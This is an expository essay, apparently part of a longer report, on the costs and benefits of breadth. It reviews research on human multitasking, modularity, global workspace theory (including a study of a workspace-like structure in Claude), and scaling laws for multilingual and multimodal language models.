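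The manuscript gives two slightly different sets of averages. In both, people got colour and position right together on 72% to 86% of trials, and colour and word on 10% to 33%. They did worst when the word and its colour disagreed, as the model predicts. Pressing a key for the word was also a little harder on its own, with about 89% correct compared with 97% for position, but this difference is too small to explain the much lower accuracy on colour and word together. The experiment was small, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

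Practice can reduce this kind of interference. *Multi-tasking costs in triple-task performance despite dual-task preparation* describes an experiment by Eric Schumacher and colleagues in which some people learned to do a visual and an auditory task together as efficiently as they did each alone. A brain-imaging study by Kelly Garner and Paul Dux found that training people on two tasks together made the patterns of brain activity for those tasks more distinct. The networks that Musslick and colleagues trained changed similarly. When the networks practised several conflicting tasks at once, the average correlation between representations of tasks with the same input fell from 0.77 to between 0.34 and 0.42, but the networks took longer to learn each task.

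If separating the representations of two tasks helps people do both at once, making those representations overlap more might help transfer. In *Stimulating prefrontal cortex facilitates training transfer by increasing representational overlap*, Wards, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2024) trained 178 people in five groups while applying real or sham electrical stimulation to the front of the brain. Multitasking training with a weak current improved performance on a visual search task that people had not practised. Among those stimulated on the left side, people whose brain activity for the trained tasks became harder to tell apart improved more on the search task. This correlation fits the model, but the overlap may not have caused the transfer.

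Sagiv and colleagues calculated when it is worth learning separate representations. They simulated a learner that faces 1,000 trials, 30% of which require more than one task. It gets a reward for each correct answer but loses part of the reward when it has to do tasks one after another. When the learner mildly preferred early rewards and separate representations took twice as long to learn as shared ones, it did better with shared ones unless doing a second task later reduced its reward by about 75%. People may therefore have good reason to learn quickly and do one thing at a time, though the researchers assumed the learning speeds instead of measuring them in people.

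### Did humans give up memory for language?

A chimpanzee called Ayumu is the best-known example of an animal outperforming people on a memory test. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University reported an experiment in which five numerals appeared on a touchscreen before white squares covered them. The task was to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When the numerals were visible for about a fifth of a second, Ayumu was right about 80% of the time, and university students about 40%. Matsuzawa suggested that human ancestors had lost some of this ability as they gained language.

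But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on the task, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. Two people are enough to show that humans can reach this level, so the original comparison does not establish that humans lost the ability. The two species could still need different amounts of practice.

*Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* later compared four chimpanzees with five people on a different task, touching four numerals in order, which was new to the people. Two of the chimpanzees, Ayumu and Cleo, took about 0.7 seconds to respond to both one-digit and two-digit numerals. People took about 1 second with one-digit numerals and 1.5 seconds with two-digit ones. The other two chimpanzees slowed down on two-digit numerals much as the people did. The chimpanzees had more practice than the people, which again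 makes the species hard to compare.

Even a clear advantage for chimpanzees would not show that language caused the loss. Humans and chimpanzees have evolved separately for millions of years, so their memories could have diverged for other reasons.

### What people pay for breadth

The clearest disadvantage of learning many skills is the practice time it takes. If skills do not transfer, someone who wants to learn ten unrelated skills that each take 1,000 hours needs about 10,000 hours. A specialist could spend all of that time on one skill. The generalist may then be worse at that skill because they have practised it less, even if learning the other nine did not interfere with it.

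The training experiments offer some evidence that such interference is small. On tests of general abilities and school subjects, children taught music did 0.03 standard deviations better than active controls, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.12. They would have done worse if learning music damaged these abilities. The experiments do not show whether a surgeon who takes up the violin loses any surgical skill.

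People also lose time when they use their skills, because they have to do tasks that share representations one at a time. A developer can avoid much of this delay by running several copies of a trained model at once, although each additional task still needs computing power.

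## How the human mind joins its specialised abilities

Running several copies of a model does not help when one task needs the result of another. Someone cooking for a guest with an allergy has to combine knowledge of food, illness and the guest's feelings. People do this all the time, but psychologists disagree about whether this relies on a single general reasoning ability or on specialised processes that exchange information.

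### Modules and central thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor shaped this debate with *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He described perception and language as modules, and thought that a separate, non-modular part of the mind forms beliefs and makes decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Modularity of Mind* lists nine features of Fodor's modules, including fast and automatic operation. The most important feature for integration is informational encapsulation, meaning that a module cannot use most of the information held elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the knowledge that they are equal does not reach the visual system.

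Central thought has no such barrier. Fodor remarked that facts about plants could in principle bear on astronomy, and some do. Trees alive in AD 774 and 775 contain extra radioactive carbon, probably from a violent solar storm. Fodor thought this openness made central thought almost impossible to explain. If any belief might be relevant, a reasoner would seem to have to search all of them before drawing a conclusion.

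Many evolutionary psychologists concluded that central thought must be modular too. They define a module more loosely than Fodor did, according to the 2009 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. In a 1992 essay, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides imagined an agent that chooses one of 100 actions every minute. It has 10,000 possible sequences of actions after two minutes and 10^120 after an hour, far too many to evaluate. They added that an animal could not learn some important lessons from its own experience, such as the harm that mating with a sibling does to later generations. They argued that evolution must therefore have supplied many specialised processes with built-in knowledge of what matters in each domain.

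The figure of 10^120 assumes the agent has no guidance. If experience narrows the choice to three sensible actions a minute, an hour still allows about 4 × 10^28 sequences of actions. But if the agent also divides the hour into six ten-minute subgoals and plans each separately, it has only about 354,000 sequences to consider. Dividing a problem into subgoals works in many domains, although choosing good subgoals takes knowledge of the domain. The argument therefore shows that a broad mind needs a lot of knowledge, but some of it could come from learning.

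Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald gave a related reply in 2005. They argued that evolution can build a module only for a problem that recurs over many generations, and that human ancestors also faced new problems. In their account, evolved motives such as hunger supply the goals, and people use working memory and reasoning by analogy to look for ways to reach them. These general mechanisms often fail, but they are useful when no module covers the problem. Chiappe and MacDonald accepted that modules exist and thought that general reasoning works partly by combining the modules' outputs. Both sides therefore need to explain how information gets from one specialised process to another.

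### Mithen's theory of separate intelligences

The archaeologist Steven Mithen proposed that this exchange is recent. In *The Prehistory of the Mind* (1996), he argued that earlier humans such as Neanderthals had separate intelligences for making tools, for understanding animals and plants, and for social life. Modern humans, in his account, developed "cognitive fluidity", in which ideas pass between these intelligences. Mithen suggested that language helped by carrying information about tools and animals into conversations that had once been only about other people.

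Mithen's evidence was a change in the objects people left behind, mostly between 60,000 and 30,000 years ago. Neanderthals made sophisticated stone tools and hunted large animals, but seemed not to make tools from bone or antler, or weapons designed for particular prey. A Neanderthal with separate intelligences might never have thought of antler as a material for tools. Modern humans made weapons for particular prey, and also an ivory figure with a human body and a lion's head, found at Hohlenstein-Stadel in Germany. Mithen saw the figure as combining knowledge of people with knowledge of animals.

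Later research weakened this case. In 2000, Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks showed that many supposedly modern behaviours appeared in Africa much earlier, at different times and places. In 2013, Marie Soressi and colleagues described bone tools for working hides that Neanderthals made in France about 50,000 years ago. Missing objects are also poor evidence about minds, because wood and leather usually decay. A sudden increase in inventions can also have a social cause. In 2009, Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas showed in a simulation that denser populations could accumulate complex skills without any change in individual minds. Mithen's theory remains possible, but the archaeological record does not distinguish it from these alternatives.

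### Finding a toy in a rectangular room

Experiments can test more directly whether a mind combines two kinds of information. Suppose someone hides a toy in a corner of a rectangular room and then turns you around with your eyes closed. If the corner has a long wall on its left and a short wall on its right, so does the corner diagonally opposite. You can use the room's shape to narrow the search to these two corners, but not to tell which one has the toy. If one wall is blue, you can find the correct corner by combining its colour with the room's shape.

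Ken Cheng reported in 1986 that disoriented rats looking for buried food often dug in the diagonally opposite corner, even when they could have identified the correct one by the brightness of the walls or the patterns and smells in the corners. In a 1994 study, Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke adapted the task for people. Children aged 18 to 24 months watched someone hide a toy in a corner of a room about four feet by six. A parent then covered the child's eyes and turned the child around several times. The children searched the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one about equally often, even when one wall was blue. Adults used the blue wall to find the correct corner.

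Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999) asked whether adults succeed because they can put the two facts into words, as in "left of the blue wall". They had adults do the task while repeating a recorded passage as they heard it, which occupied their language system. These adults searched both matching corners, much as the toddlers had. Adults who clapped along to a rhythm instead still used the blue wall. The researchers concluded that language combines information about colour with information from a module for the shape of a space.

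Studies of other animals make this conclusion hard to defend. Chicks, rhesus monkeys and a species of small fish have all combined the shape of an enclosure with a coloured wall or another landmark, although they usually had many more learning trials than the toddlers. The size of the room also matters. Amy Learmonth, Lynn Nadel and Nora Newcombe (2002) found that young children ignored a landmark in a small room but used it in a larger one.

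Kristin Ratliff and Newcombe (2008) repeated the test of adults. Repeating speech stopped adults from using the coloured wall only if nobody had told them clearly what the task would be. A spatial task interfered at least as much as the verbal one, and neither interfered in a larger room. Ratliff and Newcombe proposed that people weigh each clue by how reliable and noticeable it is. A nearby wall is a less reliable guide to direction than a distant one, because its direction from a person changes more when they take a few steps.

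Language may still make the two clues easier to combine. Jennie Pyers and colleagues (2010) tested deaf adults in Nicaragua, where a new sign language was developing. Signers who had learned an early form of the language, which marked left and right less consistently, did worse on this task than younger signers. Together, the experiments suggest that language is one way of joining information but not the only one.

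### Global workspace theory

In 1988, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed a more general mechanism, a global workspace through which specialised processes share information. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed the idea into a theory of the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe how it works:

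1. Specialised processes for vision, language, movement and so on run in parallel, without awareness.
2. Their results compete for entry to the workspace.
3. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears, activity representing the winner suddenly strengthens and spreads across the brain, an event called ignition.
4. All the specialised processes can then use the winning information, including those that produce speech. The rest has to wait or fades away.

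The theory therefore explains both the flexibility of thought and its main limit. Thought is flexible because each process can read whatever is in the workspace, without needing a separate connection to every other process. But according to Dehaene and Naccache, the workspace can handle only one representation at a time. So a person concentrating on one thing may fail to notice someone walk past in a gorilla costume, or may notice a second event hundreds of milliseconds late. The multitasking experiments pointed to another possible cause of such delays, that tasks interfere when they share representations, and both explanations could be true.

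The evidence for the workspace theory is mixed. In 2025, a research group called the Cogitate Consortium published a test on 256 people, which it had designed with supporters of this theory and of a rival. Frontal areas of the brain carried less information about what people saw than the workspace theory predicted, and the burst of activity it predicted when an image disappeared was mostly missing. The rival theory also failed some of its tests.

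### A similar structure in language models

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for a workspace inside Claude, a family of models made by their employer, Anthropic. They measured how a small change in a layer's activity affects the model's chance of producing each word, immediately or later. By averaging these effects over 1,000 passages, they found a pattern of activity for each word that makes the model ready to produce it. They called the set of these patterns the J-space.

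The patterns affected more than speech. When the model was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, such swaps produced the expected answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions.

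The model could also use one pattern for several purposes. When researchers replaced its pattern for "France" with the one for "China", it answered three different questions with China's capital, language and continent. Across sixteen kinds of question, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 53% when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. They failed mostly when the original pattern was weak, so the model may handle some information in another way.

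Some tasks did not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. In another test, the researchers removed the ten most active patterns at each point in a text, across many layers. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

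The J-space also has limited capacity. It accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. About 25 patterns were active at a time, but many concerned the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six words were present in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. The model could hold two concepts at once, but it had trouble doing multi-step arithmetic while thinking of something else.

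Dehaene and Naccache regard the finding as a landmark, though they founded the theory and so have a stake in it. They note that the study has not fully demonstrated ignition, though when Gurnee and colleagues blended the inputs for two countries, the early layers represented the mixture and the later ones settled sharply on one country. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether this resembles the competition in the brain, and they do not know what causes information to enter the J-space. Their method also finds only concepts named by a single token, and it cannot show how the model connects those concepts.

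Gurnee and colleagues did not find separate modules in Claude, which is the most important limit on applying their study to joining specialists. In Baars's theory, the brain connects processes that otherwise work in isolation, while Claude learned all its tasks in one network. The study therefore suggests that broad training can produce a shared format for information without an engineer designing one. It does not show how well such a format would connect models that developed separately.

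### Brain connections and test scores

If integration limits human intelligence, people whose brains are better connected might do better on tests of general ability. In 2007, Rex Jung and Richard Haier reviewed 37 brain-imaging studies and proposed the parieto-frontal integration theory. They argued that intelligence depends on communication between parietal areas, which combine information from the senses, and frontal areas, which test possible solutions. Aron Barbey's network neuroscience theory instead emphasises how easily the whole brain can reorganise its networks for a new problem.

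*The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026) supports Barbey's view. It reports that general ability draws on many networks and on weak, long-range connections. It also links general ability to small-world structure, in which most connections are local but a few long ones keep any two regions close. Other studies disagree about whether such whole-brain features matter. The table shows four of these studies.

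| Study | People | Measure of the whole brain | Relation to intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 79 | Efficiency of physical connections | Higher in the high-IQ group |
| Hilger and colleagues | 309 | Division into modules | None found |
| Molloy and colleagues | 5,937 children, 847 adults | Nine measures, including efficiency | Negligible |
| Buchanan and colleagues | 38,824 | Amount and quality of physical connections | About 1% to 3% of variance |

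*Brain Anatomical Network and Intelligence* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2009) had too few participants to give a reliable estimate. Hilger, Ekman and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligence is associated with the modular structure of intrinsic brain networks*, found that intelligence was related to the connections of particular regions, but not to the number or size of modules in the whole brain. Petrova (2026), in *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study*, reports that Fiona Molloy, Chandra Sripada and colleagues found much the same in far larger groups. Fifteen of the sixteen regional measures they tested in children were related to general ability. Stronger connections with neighbouring regions went with higher scores in some regions and lower scores in others, so more integration is not better everywhere in the brain.

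In the preprint *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026) used scans that trace the physical connections between brain regions. Measures based on the estimated number of connections had a typical standardised association of 0.18 with general ability, which, when squared, gives about 3% of the variance. Measures of connection quality had typical associations of 0.13 and −0.08, or about 2% and 1% of the variance.

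Even the 3% may mostly reflect brain size, because larger brains have more connections. The estimated number of connections correlated at 0.80 with brain volume. When the researchers adjusted for the size of each region, the average association for individual regions fell from 0.10 to 0.03. Total brain volume correlates at about 0.3 with general ability, explaining about 9% of the variance, so it predicts test scores better than these measures of integration do.

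The two results do not contradict each other, because Molloy's team measured activity in resting brains, while Buchanan's team measured physical connections. Barbey's theory also holds that some regions matter because they can push the brain into states that are hard to reach. Ng, Feusner and Hawco (2026) tested this idea in *Structural and dynamic functional controllability* and found that the available measures overlap too much to link each one to a different kind of intelligence.

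These weak correlations do not rule out large gains from better integration, because they describe only differences between people. If everyone's workspace holds one thing at a time, that limit cannot explain why some people score higher than others, but it could still constrain everyone.

### What people learn from one another

Some of the breadth that people attribute to the human mind comes from culture. Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On problems about space, quantity and cause, children and chimpanzees were both right about 68% of the time. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone, the children were right about 74% of the time and the apes about half as often. The researchers concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from others,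 which help them learn other skills.

The comparison favoured the children in some ways. Christophe Boesch pointed out that humans tested both groups, so only the children were tested by their own species. The children also sat with a parent. This objection applies most strongly to the social tests, where the difference was largest.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that individuals are not clever enough to survive in most of the places where humans live. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that local people processed to make it safer. The explorers skipped important steps and died, probably in part because the plant destroys vitamin B1. Their general intelligence did not make up for their lack of knowledge that others had built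 up over generations.

Culture cannot fully explain human breadth, because it depends on individuals who can learn many different things. But it changes what a machine has to do to match that breadth. Language models train on a large part of what people have written, so they can acquire knowledge from thousands of professions without rediscovering it.

### Limits of brains and limits of any system

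Several obstacles to integration come from the way brains are built. One is that long connections take up space in the skull, and larger brains need disproportionately more of them. Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski found in 2000 that a mammal with twice as much grey matter in its cortex as another typically has about 2.3 times as much white matter, the tissue that contains these connections. Computers also need space for wiring, but a data centre can be built much larger than a skull.

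Language models have different limits from people. The table shows these differences, drawing on the comparisons by Gurnee and colleagues and by Dehaene and Naccache.

| | People | Language models such as Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Held in mind at once | Three or four items | About six unrelated words |
| Access to earlier thoughts | Fades within seconds | Can retrieve them from any earlier point in the text |
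| Silent reasoning | Can continue indefinitely | Has a fixed number of steps before each token |
| Lasting memory of events | Yes | A conversation does not change the model's connections |

A machine might avoid the bottleneck. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) suggests that a system with enough capacity could make large amounts of information available to many subsystems without a special workspace. Information would then wait less to be shared, but the system would still have to select which information to combine. Four items form six pairs, while 25 items form 300 pairs and more than 33 million larger groups. A mind that could hold everything at once would face the problem of too many possibilities that Tooby and Cosmides described.

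Any system that joins specialised processes has to translate between them. If nine processes each represent information in their own way, connecting every pair in both directions takes 72 translators. With a common format, each process needs only one translator to write to it and one to read from it, or 18 in total. For 100 processes, the totals are 9,900 without a common format and 200 with one. However, any information the common format cannot express is lost.

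Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude's format consists largely of words because the model produces words, whereas people can also think in images and planned movements. A system that joined a language model to a model specialised in protein structures could therefore lose much of the specialised model's knowledge if the two had to exchange information in sentences.

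## Controlled experiments on adding tasks to one model

A developer can avoid translating between separate models by training a single network on every task. The tasks then share parameters, so learning one can improve or worsen performance on the others. Researchers have measured these effects by adding languages, images, speech and other material to a model's training and recording how its performance changes.

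### A fair comparison

To isolate the effect of breadth, a researcher has to keep the model's architecture, number of parameters and amount of data per task the same, and change only the number of tasks. Suppose each of ten tasks has 10 billion tokens of training data. The researcher trains ten specialist models with a billion parameters each, one per task, and a single generalist of the same size on all 100 billion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the generalist needs as much computation as the ten specialists together, but only a tenth of the storage.

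A researcher could instead give the generalist 10 billion tokens in total. Each task would then get a tenth of the data, and the generalist might do worse simply because it had less practice on each one. This design measures how much performance drops when a fixed amount of training data is spread across more tasks, but it can't separate interference from a shortage of data.

Over n tasks, the Generalizability Cost (GC) from *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* is:

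GC = (1/n) × Σ (specialist's accuracy on task i − generalist's accuracy on task i)

The paper gives the example of a specialist that books flights with 95% accuracy and a generalist that also books hotels, restaurants and events but manages only 80% on flights. The loss on flights is 15 points. Like any average, GC can hide a serious weakness, as these invented scores show:

| Task | Specialist | Generalist | Loss |
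|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 90 | 92 | −2 |
| Law | 80 | 83 | −3 |
| Medicine | 85 | 87 | −2 |
| Coding | 70 | 73 | −3 |
| Chess | 75 | 50 | 25 |

The losses add up to 15, so GC is only 3 points, even though the generalist is a third less accurate than the specialist at chess. The paper describes a real agent with a similar problem. It scored 43.1% overall, but 61.3% on social forum tasks and 14.6% on managing website content.

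The paper therefore recommends also reporting the standard deviation of accuracy across tasks, which in the table is 7.1 for the specialists and 14.9 for the generalist. But the standard deviation is also high when one task is harder than the rest, so the largest single loss is a clearer warning.

### How tasks interfere inside a network

For each task, the training program calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how quickly the task's loss (its prediction error) would rise if each parameter increased. The program then moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

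Suppose tasks A and B share two parameters. A's gradient is (3, 1) and B's is (−2, 1). Lowering the second parameter helps both tasks, but lowering the first helps A and harms B. The dot product of the gradients, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, shows the overall effect:

3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5

If two tasks' gradients have a negative dot product, a small gradient step on one task makes the other worse. The table shows the change in each loss, in multiples of the step size.

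| Gradient used for the step | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| A's | −10 | +5 |
| B's | +5 | −5 |
| The two added together | −5 | 0 |

Training on both tasks together halves A's progress and stops B's. If B's gradient were (1, 2), the dot product would be +5 and each task would help the other. If the dot product were zero, neither would affect the other.

In 2020, Tianhe Yu and colleagues proposed removing the part of each gradient that conflicts with the other before adding the two. In this example, A's loss would still fall by 5 and B's would now fall by 2.5. But in 2022, two research groups, led by Vitaly Kurin and Derrick Xin, found that simply adding the gradients usually worked as well as such methods if they tuned the training carefully.

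Adding parameters can also reduce the conflict. In a space with billions of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so their dot product is small relative to their lengths. Real gradients are not random, so tasks can still interfere with each other in a large network, but the network has more dimensions in which to separate them.

### What happens when a model learns more languages

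Languages are the best-measured case, because researchers can add them one at a time and test each in the same way. In 2020, Alexis Conneau and colleagues at Facebook trained models of a fixed size on between 7 and 100 languages. Performance improved from 7 to 15 languages, especially for languages with little training text, then fell as more were added. On a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. They called this decline the "curse of multilinguality" and found that a larger model reduced it.

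Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the effect on a much larger scale. They ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. From 120 of these runs, on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, and their single-language and two-language models, they derived a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data:

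L = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

Here K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training data for the language being tested. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data.

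The two exponents on K separate interference from positive transfer. Doubling the number of languages raises the parameter term by about 8%, because more languages compete for the same space. It lowers the data term by about 3%, because each language benefits from text in the others. The overall effect depends on the relative size of the two terms. If they are equal in a model with one language, going to 50 languages raises their sum by about 20%. If the data term starts 3.5 times as large as the parameter term, the sum falls slightly until there are about five languages, then rises to less than 1% above its starting value at 50 languages. The law can therefore reproduce the pattern Conneau's team found.

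These figures apply when each new language has as much data as the others. When Longpre and colleagues kept the total data fixed, so that adding languages left less data for each one, loss appeared to rise steadily with the number of languages.

### The price of doubling the number of languages

Longpre and colleagues also calculated how to add languages with the least compute without making the model worse at those it already covers. According to a shorter article also titled *ATLAS* (Longpre and Ebrahimi, 2026), doubling the number of languages this way requires 1.18 times as many parameters and 1.66 times as much training data. Since there are twice as many languages, each needs 83% of the data it needed before.

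The table extends this using the law's implied exponents. Every figure is a multiple of the original model's, except the data per language.

| Languages | Parameters | Total data | Data per language | Training computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.18 | 1.66 | 83% | 1.96 |
| 4 times | 1.40 | 2.74 | 68% | 3.84 |
| 8 times | 1.66 | 4.5 | 57% | 7.5 |
| 32 times | 2.3 | 12.4 | 39% | 29 |

A model with 32 times as many languages would therefore need little more than twice the parameters, but 29 times the training compute. The last row is less certain than the others because small errors in the exponents add up over five doublings.

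The calculation also assumes that enough text exists. The collection that Longpre and colleagues used has 2.8 trillion tokens of English and 770 million of Swahili, about 0.03% as many. A developer who runs out of Swahili text has to repeat it, and the researchers found that returns diminish after many repeats.

### Which languages help each other

The effect varies widely between pairs of languages. Longpre and colleagues compared 2-billion-parameter models trained on one language with models of the same size trained half on that language and half on another. A score of zero means that the bilingual model needs exactly twice as many tokens in total to reach the same loss, so the second language neither helps nor hurts.

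The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a writing system and −0.39 for pairs that do not. If the one-language model was trained on 42 billion tokens, a score of −0.23 means that the bilingual model needed about 47 billion tokens of that language, or 12% more, as well as 47 billion of the other. A score of −0.39 means it needed about 20% more of each language than the one-language model used. Some pairs, such as Spanish and Portuguese, helped each other. In larger models, pairs that interfered with each other had scores closer to zero.

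How much one language helped another did not predict how much it was helped in return. The correlation between the two directions was −0.11 over all pairs, although related languages with the same script tended to help each other about equally. Longpre and colleagues measured only about 80 pairs directly and predicted the rest from how a multilingual model changed after further training on one language. When tested on measured pairs, these predictions accounted for 85% of the variation, so they are a fairly good guide to the overall pattern but less reliable for any one pair.

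In an earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, Yifei He and colleagues assumed that the loss for a family of languages depends only on that family's share of the data. Longpre and colleagues compared how well that law and their own predict the loss for unseen mixtures of languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the earlier law scored 0.70 and the new one scored 0.82. A language's own share of the data therefore predicts much of its loss, but accounting for the other languages improves the prediction.

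Another experiment tested whether a specialist model benefits from starting with a broad one. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on about 420 languages was trained further on just one. At first it did better than a new model trained only on that language, but the new model overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The comparison leaves out the computing used to train the multilingual model, and a developer can reuse that model for many specialists. Broad training therefore helps a specialist when data or computing is limited, but with enough of both, it can be better to specialise from the beginning.

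### Text, images and speech in one model

Languages have a lot in common, so adding images or speech is a harder test of breadth. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, converted text, images, speech, code and descriptions of molecules into tokens, so that a single network could learn them all. They ran over 250 experiments and fitted this law for a model trained equally on two kinds of data, i and j:

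L(i and j) = [L(i) + L(j)] / 2 − C + A / N^α + B / (D_i + D_j)^β

The first term is the average loss of two specialists, each with as many parameters as the combined model. C is the greatest possible benefit from what the two kinds of data have in common. The last two terms are the penalties for sharing a limited number of parameters and learning from a limited amount of data. They shrink as the model size N and the amounts of data D grow, while C stays the same.

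Suppose C is 0.20, the parameter penalty is 0.15 and the data penalty is 0.10. The combined model is then worse than the specialists by 0.05. If α is 0.3, using ten times as many parameters halves the parameter penalty to 0.075, and the combined model becomes better by 0.025. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where C equals the sum of the two penalties the competition barrier. Past this point, the combined model does better on average than two specialists that together have twice as many parameters.

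They predicted that a model would need the least compute to cross this barrier for speech and text if it had 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens of training data. They then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier. This is good evidence for the law, which correctly predicted the result for a model more than four times as large as any they had used to fit it. But they tested only one pair at this size, and for less related kinds of data, C could be too small for a model to cross the barrier at any practical scale.

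The smaller models also showed interference during training. In a speech and text model with 2.7 billion parameters, performance on speech stopped improving for about 15,000 training steps while the average over both kinds of data kept improving. Task B stalls in the same way in the two-parameter example above. These pauses were rarer in larger models.

Later work suggests that developers don't need separate networks for different kinds of data. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Mustafa Shukor and colleagues of 457 models trained on images and text. Models that processed both kinds of data together from the start did better than other designs at small sizes and about as well at large sizes. The 2026 paper also points out a flaw in several studies of this kind. Adding plain text to a set of captioned images lowers the share of captioned images in the data but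 also increases the total amount of data, so researchers cannot tell which change affected the result.

### Unequal interference

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, fitted a law for text, images and audio together. They trained 268 mixture-of-experts models with 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters. Their law replaces the model's actual size, N, with the size that is effectively available to one kind of data:

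effective parameters = N × exp[c × (1 − h)]

Here h is that kind's share of the training data, and c is a fitted number that is negative when other data takes up useful space. If c were −0.5, a model with 8 billion parameters would act like one with 7.2 billion for text that made up 80% of its data, but like one with only 5.1 billion for audio that made up 10%. A domain with a small share of the training data can therefore lose much more from breadth than the average suggests.

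A second part of the law allows each kind of data to help or harm each of the others by a different amount. Images strongly interfered with learning audio, and text and images interfered with each other. Audio had almost no effect on either. A developer could therefore add audio to a text model with little loss in text performance, but adding images would make it harder to maintain good audio performance.

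Data supply was another limit. Training on the same images or audio more than twice helped little. Five passes over 5 billion tokens worked worse than a single pass over about 15 billion unique tokens.

Khandelwal and colleagues tested the law on three training runs not used to fit it, including one with a 12.6-billion-parameter model. Eight of the nine predicted losses were within 2.6% of the measured ones. The exception came from a text-only model trained further on a mixture with only 20% text. Its loss on text rose sharply and did not settle, whereas a similar model given 80% text stayed close to the prediction. This resembles the interference that Holton and colleagues found when people and networks learned one rule after another.

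The study found little sign of speech and text helping each other. This doesn't contradict Aghajanyan and colleagues, who had predicted that competition would turn into mutual help at more than twice the size of the study's largest model.

### How many facts a model can store

Some facts have little in common that a model could reuse. Knowing the capital of Peru, for example, doesn't help it remember the boiling point of ethanol. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated how many such facts a language model can hold. They generated biographies of imaginary people with random birth dates, universities, employers and other details. Because they knew the number of possibilities for each detail, they could calculate how much information the biographies contained and how much of it a trained model had stored.

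Models of many sizes stored about two bits per parameter if they saw each fact about 1,000 times in training, and about one bit if they saw it 100 times. Each imaginary person had about 48 bits of information, so at two bits per parameter, a million people would take up about 24 million parameters. At the same rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li think is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

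The number of parameters needed for unrelated facts therefore grows in direct proportion to the number of facts, whereas doubling the number of languages takes only 1.18 times as many parameters. Additional languages need fewer parameters because they describe the same world and often share words and grammar. A new domain such as medicine combines shared skills with unrelated facts, since a doctor uses ordinary language and reasoning but also has to know thousands of drugs.

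Random biographies are an artificial test, and a model could store real facts more compactly when they follow patterns. The order and mixture of the data also matter. Allen-Zhu and Li found that adding a lot of useless text could greatly reduce how much useful knowledge a model stored. They also found that marking the useful text with its source largely prevented this.

Even so, storage for facts is unlikely to keep a machine from being broader than a person. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that people retain about a billion bits over a lifetime. At two bits per parameter, that would fit in a model with 500 million parameters. Landauer based his estimate on tests of memory for material such as words and pictures, so it leaves out much of what a skilled person can do.

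### Mixtures of experts

Mixture-of-experts models can store more knowledge without a proportional increase in computation because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Some of their layers consist of smaller networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores.

Khandelwal and colleagues trained models with 16 such experts in each layer. Each token went to two of them and to one more expert that all tokens shared. The largest model had 12.6 billion parameters but used only 3.8 billion for any one token, so it needed about 30% of the arithmetic of a standard network with the same number of parameters. All 12.6 billion still had to be available, because the next token might need different experts. At two bytes each, they take up about 25 gigabytes.

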